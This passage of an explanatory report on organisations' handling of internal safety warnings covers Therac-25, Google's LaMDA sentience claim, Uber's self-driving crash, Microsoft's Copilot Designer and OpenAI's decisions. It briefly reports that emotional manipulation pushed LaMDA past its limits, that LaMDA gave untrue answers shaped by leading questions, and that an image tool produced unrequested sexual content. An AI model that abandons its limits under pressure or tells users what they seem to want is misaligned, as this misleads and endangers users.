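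Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, then found the same error in the older Therac-20. Students trained on his machine, and its fuses blew whenever a new class began to edit prescriptions in unusual ways. The hardware circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the error had caused inconvenience but no injuries.

### What changed, and the second fault

AECL stopped insisting that an overdose was impossible once Hager gave it a sequence of keys that produced one. On 15 April it filed an accident report with the FDA and wrote to every user, telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The FDA had already begun investigating after hearing from the Texas health department. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and rejected AECL's letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger. It ordered AECL to notify users again and submit a plan for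 correcting the machine.

The FDA also began asking how AECL built and tested its software. AECL replied that it had no single test plan, and the two sides exchanged revised plans for more than a year. Reproducing the fault had proved that one error was real, but the first version of the plan focused mainly on preventing a repeat of the Tyler overdoses. In September AECL claimed its changes "virtually" eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those in Tyler. A different error then injured a sixth patient while hospitals were still using the machines.

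On 17 January 1987 a man in Yakima was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to line him up, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back. The beam came on with the mirror still in its path. After two attempts at treatment, the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April of complications related to the overdose.

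The fault here was in a counter. While the machine was getting ready, the program repeatedly added one to a number in its memory, and it checked the turntable's position only if that number was not zero. The number was stored in a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had given the command at exactly that moment. If the timing was random, a tester would have needed about 177 attempts for an even chance of seeing the fault. AECL corrected it by setting the number to the same nonzero value on every pass.

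AECL's engineers could not reproduce this accident, but they responded differently from the year before. The hospital's physicist exposed film with the turntable in the mirror position and got a pattern like the one on a film left under the patient. After a week of checking the hardware, AECL examined the software and found the error. Nine days after the accident, the company phoned users and told them how to avoid the error. The stripes on the patient's chest also led the hospital to reopen its 1985 case and conclude that the first woman had received an overdose too.

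AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident, but AECL had not yet installed them. The FDA no longer trusted repairs to individual errors. One of its directors wrote that he was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous faults. On 10 February the agency asked AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and Canada's regulator did the same. The final plan, dated July 1987, added a hardware circuit to cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. It also included the independent check on the turntable that Hamilton's consultant had recommended 22 months earlier.

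### Who had to tell the regulator

The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History* dates the first reporting duty to December 1984, six months before Yarborough's injury. Companies that learned of deaths, serious injuries or certain malfunctions involving their devices had to notify the agency. The FDA did not apply this rule to foreign manufacturers, but importers had to report, so the formal duty for a Canadian machine may have rested with its importer. Hospitals did not have to tell the FDA or the manufacturer.

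Hospitals seldom volunteered reports of device problems, according to a 1997 account by the GAO, Congress's investigative office. *What is Medical Device Reporting (MDR)?* cites a 1986 GAO study that found less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The more serious the problem, the less likely anyone was to report it.

Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. From November 1991 hospitals had to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they did not know who had made the device. They also had to send the FDA regular summaries of their reports. In July 1996 the FDA extended manufacturers' reporting duty to foreign companies. Since 1998 the law has protected the identity of hospitals that report, with exceptions for enforcement and for contact with the manufacturer.

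These rules would have closed only some of the gaps in the Therac-25 case. Marietta and Yakima would have had to send their first injury reports to AECL, the company that had told them an overdose was impossible. The FDA might have learned of the injuries only from a later summary. The hospitals would also have needed to link the injuries to the machine, and Yakima's staff had stopped doing so after reading AECL's letter. Leveson argues that the FDA still puts more effort into collecting reports of accidents with such machines than into preventing the accidents.

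## Google's LaMDA: a report that most experts thought mistaken

In 2022 Google rejected a report that was probably false, unlike the true reports that AECL rejected. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, told its executives that the company's unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. Nearly every expert who commented thought he was mistaken, and Google fired him that July.

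### How Lemoine came to believe it

LaMDA was a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words, many of them from informal conversation (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022, *Deanthropomorphising NLP*). Crowd workers then rated its answers for qualities such as how sensible and interesting they were, and Google adjusted the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly.

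Lemoine had worked at Google for seven years and belonged to its Responsible AI group. In autumn 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA would produce discriminatory or hateful language. The case became public through a *Washington Post* report by Tiku (2022), *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. She describes how he talked to the chatbot about religion and noticed that its answers referred to its rights and personhood. Lemoine, who was also an ordained Christian mystic priest, told her that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment.

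That order of events suggests he was looking for confirmation. He gave a different account after his dismissal. In TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, he called LaMDA's sentience a working hypothesis and said he had spent months alternately gathering support for it and designing experiments to disprove it. The one experiment he described instead tested whether emotional manipulation could get LaMDA to do things its developers thought impossible, and he said it could. He also asked LaMDA for consent before each experiment, and its answer was always yes.

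### What he gave the executives

In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives an edited interview with LaMDA, which he and an unnamed colleague had assembled from nine conversations held on 28 and 30 March. Lemoine (2022) discloses the edits in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*. The two shortened the conversations, reordered some exchanges and marked the questions they had reworded. They left LaMDA's answers as generated, apart from joining a few together. They supplied the full transcripts, listed when the conversations should appear in Google's logs, and invited anyone with access to check. They also acknowledged that LaMDA's personality could vary between conversations, and wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether it was sentient.

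The main weakness was that Lemoine asked leading questions. Near the start, he typed that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA's answer began "Absolutely". Later he typed that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that LaMDA was a person. He raised the possibility that he was projecting, but he asked LaMDA about it, and its answer could not settle the matter. Some of LaMDA's answers were plainly untrue, such as one about enjoying time with friends and family.

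Tiku got a different answer when she asked LaMDA, at Lemoine's flat in early June, whether it ever thought of itself as a person. The answer was no, with the description "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that she had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it had given her the robot she seemed to want. He may have been right, but if LaMDA's account of itself depended on what the user seemed to want, his own leading questions could have produced the answers that convinced him.

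### How Google reviewed the claim

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim and dismissed it. Two days before Tiku's story appeared, Agüera y Arcas himself argued in *The Economist* that neural networks were moving towards consciousness. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns, found no evidence for the claim and a good deal against it, and told Lemoine so.

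In public, Google mostly stated its conclusion rather than its reasons. Its best argument was that such systems imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences and can do so on any topic. In Android Central's *Engineer claims Google's AI is sentient*, Gabriel gave the example of a user who asks what it is like to be an ice cream dinosaur and gets text about melting and roaring. He also pointed out that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that Google knew of nobody else who had made such wide-ranging claims. This is weaker evidence, because those people may not have been looking for sentience, and Lemoine had a co-author. The company also cited 11 earlier reviews of LaMDA, but by Gabriel's description these measured quality, safety and factual accuracy, so a system could pass or fail all of them whether or not it had feelings.

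Lemoine says he asked the head of Responsible Innovation what evidence would convince her, and she replied, "Nothing. Programs can't be sentient." He also told NPR that a vice president had laughed at him and said Google did not take souls seriously, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022). In a report carried by the Deccan Herald, he said the human resources department had repeatedly questioned his sanity and asked if he had seen a psychiatrist recently. The same report says the company had suggested he take mental health leave. Lemoine is the only source for the quoted remarks.

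### The lawyer, Congress and the press

Lemoine invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA. He denies hiring the lawyer and maintains that LaMDA "chose to retain his services" (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). According to Lemoine, the lawyer began making filings on LaMDA's behalf, Google sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the lawyer then backed off for fear of losing his licence. Google denies sending such a letter.

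He also spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical activities at Google. The day before his suspension, he gave a US senator's office documents that he said were evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology.

On 6 June Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to an internal mailing list of 200 people under the subject "LaMDA is sentient" and asked them to take good care of LaMDA. No one responded. The *Post* published its story on 11 June, and Lemoine posted the interview online.

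Google dismissed Lemoine in late July. CNN (2022) reported that the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said it had reviewed them extensively. Google said it fired him because he had persistently violated employment and data security policies despite "lengthy engagement" with him on the subject. Lemoine presented his disclosures as deliberate, telling TechTarget that the public learns what happens inside AI companies only when engineers risk their careers by "going rogue". He could have acted for that reason and still have violated Google's policies through what he disclosed.

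### Argument and ridicule

AI researchers often quarrel in public, but almost all agreed that Lemoine was wrong, according to Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*. Many also mocked him. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Nonsense on Stilts*, argued that LaMDA matched patterns in human language without connecting them to the world, and that people readily see minds where there are none, as they see faces in a cinnamon bun. He added that Lemoine seemed to have fallen in love with "a spreadsheet for words". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside.

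Marcus had asked for access to LaMDA and had not received it. He didn't need access to make his argument, which was based on how all such models work. But Lemoine claimed that LaMDA differed from other models, and nobody outside Google could check that.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, read a shortened version of the document and saw a computer program, not a person. She was kinder about Lemoine, its author, whom she used to introduce to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". She and her co-leader, Timnit Gebru, had warned Google that people might come to believe such systems were sentient. Google had forced both of them out by early 2021. Even if Lemoine's report was poor evidence about LaMDA, it strongly supported their warning.

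Critics also disagreed about who had encouraged his belief. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, blamed companies that advertised language models as a step towards human-like intelligence. In February 2022 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted that large models may be "slightly conscious". Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, called Lemoine's belief a wake-up call but did not think the company's statements had contributed to the confusion.

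### Whether talk about feelings is evidence

The main objection to Lemoine's claim is that LaMDA would have generated the same sentences without any feelings. It was trained on text in which many people described joy, loneliness and the fear of death. The engineer's alarm in the first section was informative because she was eight times as likely to raise it when the hazard was real than when it wasn't. But if a chatbot is equally likely to produce "I feel sad" whether or not it feels anything, the sentence is no evidence either way.

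In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) describes a simple test that shows how little such answers mean. Reed Berkowitz asked OpenAI's GPT-3 Lemoine's leading question with the word "not" added, so that the question assumed the model was not sentient. In some runs GPT-3 agreed that it was not sentient, and in another it said that it was. LaMDA's developers had likewise shown that an opening prompt could make it answer as if it were Mount Everest.

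The objection removes Lemoine's evidence but does not prove him wrong. Chalmers accepts it, though he notes that we rely on what other people say as a guide to their consciousness. He thinks the models' broad abilities give some limited reason to take seriously the idea that they are conscious. A fairer test, which he takes from Susan Schneider and Ed Turner, would use a system trained on text that contained nothing about consciousness. If the system still described experience convincingly, imitation would be a much weaker explanation.

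Lemoine replied that LaMDA, unlike GPT-3, had a consistent personality and remembered him across conversations. Shardlow and Przybyła answer that a trained model of this kind has a fixed network and learns nothing from its conversations. This part of the dispute is factual, and Google's engineers could have settled it by checking whether any part of the system stored earlier chats and fed them into new ones.

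Shardlow and Przybyła go further and argue that LaMDA could not be conscious. They rely on integrated information theory, which requires the parts of a conscious system to affect one another closely. LaMDA's network passes information in only one direction, and each run adds only one word to the next run's input. The argument depends on this theory, which slightly under half of the consciousness researchers in a survey cited by Chalmers accepted or found promising.

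Chalmers allowed for several views of what consciousness requires. He listed six things that the language models of the time arguably lacked, such as biology, senses and a unified self, and supposed a one-in-three chance that each is necessary for consciousness. If the six are independent, the chance that none of them is necessary is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. He warned against taking the numbers too seriously and put the probability that the models were conscious somewhere under 10%. Even a probability that low is incompatible with the reply Lemoine says he got, that no evidence could ever matter.

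In 2022 Lemoine typed to LaMDA that nobody knew how to find feelings among its billions of weights. Researchers have since begun to examine models' internal activity as well as their words. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness, and the models consistently denied being sentient. The researchers then used classifiers, programs trained on the models' internal activity to detect underlying beliefs, and found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. Their method tests what a model in effect believes about itself, which could be mistaken. It still improves on reading transcripts, because training can lead a model to deny sentience as easily as to claim it.

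Some companies now treat the question as a research subject. Anthropic announced a programme on the possible welfare of its models in April 2025, and that August it let some of them end abusive conversations. Lemoine had not changed his mind when Futurism interviewed him in 2023.

### How a company could handle such a report

Even an unlikely claim can be worth a quick first check, and much of Lemoine's document was easy to check. A reviewer could have read the nine transcripts, asked LaMDA the leading questions again with their meaning reversed, and had a colleague who had not heard the theory hold a neutral conversation with it. Google may have done all of this, but its public statements don't describe any tests. It would also have helped if Lemoine and the reviewer had each said beforehand what result would change their mind. By Lemoine's account, Google's reviewer refused to do so, and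 Lemoine's explanation of Tiku's conversation suggests that he would have found it difficult too.

When a company rejects a report in writing, it should name the reviewers and the version of the system, describe what they tried, and state what new evidence would reopen the case. The version matters because the chat program Lemoine used did not show which model was answering, although his document named a colleague who could find out. Without such a record, a manager may reject a better-supported report about a later model by saying that the company settled the question in 2022.

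The reviewer should also assess each claim in the report separately, because an ordinary safety finding is easy to overlook in an argument about sentience. Lemoine found that emotional pressure could push LaMDA past its limits, and other testers could have tried to repeat that result without taking a view on whether LaMDA was sentient. He says that the data he gave Google made the company more cautious about developing the technology.

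The effect on other employees is harder to manage. An employer that ignored Lemoine's disclosures would have trouble enforcing confidentiality against anyone else. But his colleagues saw a man make a strange claim, get no answer from a list of 200 people and lose his job within weeks. An engineer who later saw a model do something she could not explain might reasonably have kept it to herself. Google could not control what people wrote on Twitter, but it could have made sure that nobody laughed at him in a meeting or brought his mental health into the review. It could also have had different people judge his claim and his conduct.

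### Whether the law would have protected him

Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient would probably have failed a reasonable-belief test. He seems to have been sincere, he had months of direct experience with the system, and he documented his evidence openly. But the test requires good grounds, and he wrote on Twitter that his opinions on its sentience were "based on my religious beliefs". An engineer in his position would also be expected to know that training on human text could explain LaMDA's answers. A narrower claim, that Google had no method for telling whether a system was sentient and should develop one, would have been much easier to defend.

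Even with excellent evidence, Lemoine would have had difficulty meeting the substantial and specific danger standard, which is meant for threats to the public. The possible victim in his report was LaMDA, which he feared Google would experiment on without its consent. Someone who reports cruelty to laboratory animals can often cite a law against it and contact an inspector who enforces that law, but Lemoine had no such law or inspector for a chatbot.

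The same conversations could have supported reports that fit these laws better. Google's paper on LaMDA, published in January 2022, had warned that people might share personal thoughts with chatbots that impersonate humans. That is a risk to the public whether or not the chatbot feels anything. A system that abandons its limits under emotional pressure is also a public risk if users can exploit this to get dangerous help. Lemoine's complaint about religious discrimination had the most familiar legal basis, because it concerned Google's treatment of a human employee.

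## Warnings inside Uber, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2018–2025

Google at least told Lemoine that it had examined his claim and rejected it. An employee who raises a concern may get no decision, or get one from people who do not have to explain it. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company had gone five days without making a decision on a manager's warning.

### Robbie Miller's email

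Robbie Miller was an operations manager in the group that ran road tests for Uber's self-driving cars. He had also worked on Uber's self-driving trucks and Google's self-driving cars. On 13 March 2018 he sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, according to The Information, which published the email that December.

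Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He said a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and the fleet was hitting something every 15,000 miles. The operators, who sat behind the wheel in case the software failed, had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Miller blamed both the technology and the operators. He thought Uber had not properly vetted or trained several of them and rarely dismissed those who repeatedly drove badly.

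Miller was just as worried about how Uber handled incidents. When a car drove along a pavement for several metres, the company "essentially ignored" it until he spoke up. He wrote that he would not have been surprised if Google's project had grounded its whole fleet for weeks after such an incident. In another incident, Uber's car avoided a collision only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. MyJoyOnline reports that senior managers left the logs of such events unread for days or weeks. After a near-crash in November 2017, Miller had written a report and urged the team to investigate, but was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018).

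Miller proposed several remedies:

- Put two people in every car, one to watch the road and the other to monitor the software.
- Cut the fleet by up to 85%, which he suspected would not slow development.
- Stop testing after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately.
- Let anyone on the project, from developers to operators, ground the fleet over a safety problem.
- Give more staff access to the database of incidents.

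By his own figures, the rule to stop after every accident would have halted testing every other day, so Uber could not have adopted it without making other changes first. His request for a second crew member was much easier to meet, because Uber had used two-person crews until the previous autumn.

The executives reportedly did not reply to the email. Miller's superior told him that the team would review the issue, according to Gizmodo. Miller left for another job three days after sending the email. There is no sign that Uber forced him out, and having a new job probably made it easier to write so bluntly. But his departure also removed the person most likely to ask about the review.

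### Which of his warnings fitted the crash

On the evening of 18 March, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator was alone in the car. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked up about one second before the impact.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave her distraction as the probable cause. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. It attributed all three faults to an inadequate safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine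 how an organisation handles risk. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations carried out the safety manager's duties.

Miller's request for a second person in each car was the one most relevant to the crash. The NTSB found that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and taken away someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her of her duties. It would also have been hard for her to watch television for 40 minutes with a colleague beside her. Uber had removed the second operator so it could run more cars. Its Tempe centre employed 254 operators for 40 cars, enough for three two-person crews per car, so it could probably have gone back to two operators per car within days.

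His criticism of the operators was only partly relevant. This operator had completed Uber's three-week training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the investigators ruled out her experience and knowledge as factors. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The company was sometimes strict, dismissing nine of the 18 operators it caught breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The greater problem was that supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the operator-facing camera in every car, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible breach.

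Miller was right that the technology was unsafe, but the faults that mattered in Tempe were more specific than his warning. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software determined 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for a full second. The designers had added this delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms and give the operator time to take over. The software then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because the designers had ruled out emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe.

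Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving, because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that system working. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the system would have worked.

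Miller's accident figures are hard to reconcile with the official ones. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, about two a month, whereas he described around 14 cases of damage in February alone. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle had hit Uber's. He may have included minor scrapes and accidents while a person was driving, which would explain the gap but also make his figures weaker evidence about the software than they seem. But Gizmodo reports that The Information confirmed the email's assertions with 20 current and former employees.

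### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. One source said the review that followed took up points from Miller's email. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state a week later. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car and drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. It had set up a separate safety department, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds.

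The new rules included "concern reporting", which let any employee of the unit report a problem and request a suspension of testing. Before the crash, Uber had encouraged operators to report their own and their peers' policy breaches. The new system also covered decisions by the people who ran the tests. It was still weaker than Miller's proposal because employees could not stop the cars themselves. The NTSB describes the procedure but does not say how often employees used it or what managers did with the requests.

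By the time the press published the email, Uber was about to resume testing with several of the changes Miller had wanted. The death and the investigations had done more to bring about those changes than his warning or its publication. Miller became chief safety officer at a company that develops driver-assistance systems for trucks, and in 2019 he published a study arguing that self-driving test cars caused more injuries per mile than experienced human drivers. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) notes that he praised his new employer in the study and raises the question of how much of it was a sales pitch.

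### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

An outsider would have needed Uber's logs to check Miller's claims, but anyone with Microsoft's Copilot Designer, which makes pictures from written requests, could look for the problem Shane Jones found. Jones, a principal software engineering manager at Microsoft, had been testing the tool in his free time. In December 2023 he warned the company that the tool was producing violent and sexual images. His examples included demons about to eat an infant and women in underwear kneeling beside a crashed car, according to Windows Central.

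Jones's most important finding was that users did not have to ask for such pictures. He reported that the prompt "car accident" alone sometimes made the tool add a sexualised picture of a woman. When a request is harmless, a company cannot blame the user for tricking its software into making an offensive picture. Microsoft also offered the Android app with an "E for Everyone" rating, so the user might be a child.

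Copilot Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, and Microsoft at first told Jones to take his findings to OpenAI. He told the Associated Press that he did, in an article carried by Fortune (2024). The referral made some sense, because he considered the model itself the core of the problem. Quartz notes that OpenAI had already written in October 2023 that DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive content nobody had asked for. But Jones also said that OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT, did not produce the same harmful images, because the two companies had added different safeguards to the model. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without waiting for OpenAI.

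That December he published a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He later wrote to the board that Microsoft's legal department, according to a manager, had "demanded that I delete the post, which I reluctantly did". He also took his concerns to the US Senate's Commerce Committee and the attorney general of Washington, Microsoft's home state. He said he had repeatedly asked the company to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating.

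Microsoft could easily have met the smaller request, because a new age rating needs no research and no change to the model. The new rating would have been reasonable even if Jones had overstated how often the pictures appeared. By the earlier calculation, a remedy that easy is worth adopting on weak evidence. The evidence here was fairly strong, since the model's maker had described a milder form of the fault.

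In March 2024 Jones wrote to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and posted the letter on LinkedIn. He accused Microsoft of marketing the tool as safe for everyone despite known risks. In a second letter, he asked Microsoft's directors for an independent review of how the company handled reports of incidents involving its AI, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. Both letters went to appropriate recipients, since the FTC polices misleading marketing and the board is responsible for fixing a failing reporting process.

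Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns in line with its policies, and that it had recommended its internal reporting channels to Jones, who had already been reporting internally for three months. The company had recently added safeguards against fake pornographic pictures of real people, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* notes, but these dealt with deliberate misuse more than with his complaint. CNBC, which broke the story, had itself produced pictures similar to those Jones reported. Two days after its first report, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the requests it had tried, though "car accident" still produced violent images.

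Blocking particular words is quick, but it removes only the examples that a reporter happened to publish. AECL took a similar approach when it told hospitals to tape over one key of the Therac-25. The FTC could in principle have demanded more, but it does not resolve individual complaints and usually keeps its investigations confidential, so a person who writes to it may never learn whether anyone acted.

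### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to tell the Canadian police about a customer who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. Although this case concerned a customer rather than a faulty machine, the staff who wanted to call the police faced the same difficulty as Miller and Jones, because other people in the company made the decision.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack on 10 February 2026. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI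 also discovered a second account, which the attacker had opened after the ban and which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

The lawsuits Bond describes allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people. The complaints also allege that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him rejected the investigators' advice to call the police, and that Sam Altman approved the rejection. They make this second allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any part.

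OpenAI's threshold of a credible and imminent risk was strict. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. It also says that some staff pressed for more referrals, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy. The lawyers had a serious point, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction or vent their anger, and a mistaken referral can bring armed police to an innocent person's door.

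OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. They now allow that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She dated the work with these experts to "several months ago", so at least some of it preceded the attack. A company that relaxes such a rule could also apply the new version to its old cases, starting with those on which its staff had disagreed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked for a similar review in March, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year.

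This does not prove that a call to the police would have prevented the killings. The police would have had about eight months to act, but they might have found no grounds to. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 5 December 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered OpenAI to make the attacker's messages public. The messages will at least help outsiders judge whether OpenAI applied its old threshold reasonably.

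### What one employee could have done

A reviewer who disagreed with the decision in June 2025 could have kept arguing inside the company, asked for the reasons in writing, or suggested that an outside expert look at the messages. None of these steps would have breached the customer's confidentiality, but they would have left the decision with the same company and perhaps the same people.

An employee could easily have called the police without the company, but it was unclear whether the law would have protected them. The concern was probably well founded, since several colleagues who did this work shared it. But whistleblower laws mainly protect reports about an employer's own conduct or products, and this threat came from a customer. The employee might have argued that the company's refusal to act was the danger, though the refusal followed the company's published standard at the time and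 broke no obvious law. The employee would also have had to give the police enough private information to identify the user, because a warning without a name would have been useless.

Some staff did eventually speak to *The Wall Street Journal*. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026, and its claim that company leaders overruled the safety team relies on what those staff said, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The disclosures may therefore help protect other people, although they came too late for the victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

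Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the law should require AI companies to report violent threats instead of leaving the choice to them. A clear duty would also help employees, who could cite it when arguing with a manager. But a company that fears punishment only for failing to report will report too much.

### How quickly the companies answered

| | Who could act | First response | What happened once outsiders knew |
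|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Executives, who could ground the cars at once | A promise to review the issue | Testing stopped the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with two people per car |
| Microsoft | Product managers, who could add safeguards or change the age rating | A referral to OpenAI | Microsoft blocked some requests within two days of the press report |
| OpenAI | Company decision-makers, who could alert the police | A ban on the account, without a referral | The company described looser criteria 16 days after the attack and said it would now make the referral |

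OpenAI's staff got the fastest decision of the three, in the same month that the system flagged the account. Jones spent about three months on internal reports, a referral and approaches to officials before he wrote to the FTC. Miller was promised a review, but the crash happened before it was finished, so nobody can say how long it would have taken. Reports can also run into problems besides delay. OpenAI's reviewers needed someone to reconsider a quick decision, while Jones needed someone at Microsoft to accept that the company was responsible for fixing the problem.

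Deadlines for replying would have helped Jones most. OpenAI's current hotline sets a deadline of two days for an acknowledgement and 30 days for an update. If Uber had followed those deadlines, Miller would have received his acknowledgement by Thursday, but Herzberg would still have died that Sunday, and the update would not have been due until April.

Miller's warning justified a temporary precaution while Uber checked whether he was right. The company could have put a second person back in each car that week and removed them later if the review found no need. Microsoft could have given its app an adult rating for a month while it checked the warning it had received. OpenAI had no equally harmless option, because it could not take back a user's name after giving it to the police. But it could have asked an independent expert to read the messages before closing the case.

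## OpenAI in 2024: exit agreements and the call for a right to warn

Employees who cannot persuade their company to act may leave and speak as outsiders. Until May 2024, people who did this at OpenAI risked losing most of what they had earned there. To keep their shares, they had to promise never to criticise the company, and OpenAI forbade them to mention the promise.

### How the exit papers worked

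OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave them a share in the company's future profits. The units vested over time, and employees would normally have thought of vested units as their own. When employees left, OpenAI asked them to sign a general release, a contract in which they gave up legal claims against the company. The release also contained a non-disclosure agreement and a non-disparagement clause.

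The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms on 17 May in an article for Vox (2024). She wrote that the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

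OpenAI offered leavers nothing for signing except the units they had already earned. In a second article five days later, Piper described two cases in which leavers had only seven days to decide. She also reported that OpenAI had warned leavers that they could not take part in the sales of units it organised unless they signed. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could normally sell units only in these sales, so it could make the units almost useless to their owner without cancelling them.

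Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He had joined in 2022 to work on AI governance, and he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He told *The New York Times* that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, so he did not lose the money.

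He could not have known that when he decided. Even if he had seen only a one in ten chance of OpenAI carrying out its threat, refusing would have cost him $170,000 on average, while signing would have cost him nothing. An employee with vague doubts about safety and no plans to speak publicly would have had a strong reason to sign. If the employee's doubts became more serious a year later, it would have been too late to back out.

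### The company's reversal

When Piper asked about the terms, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources said this was a change of policy. Vox reported that when she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

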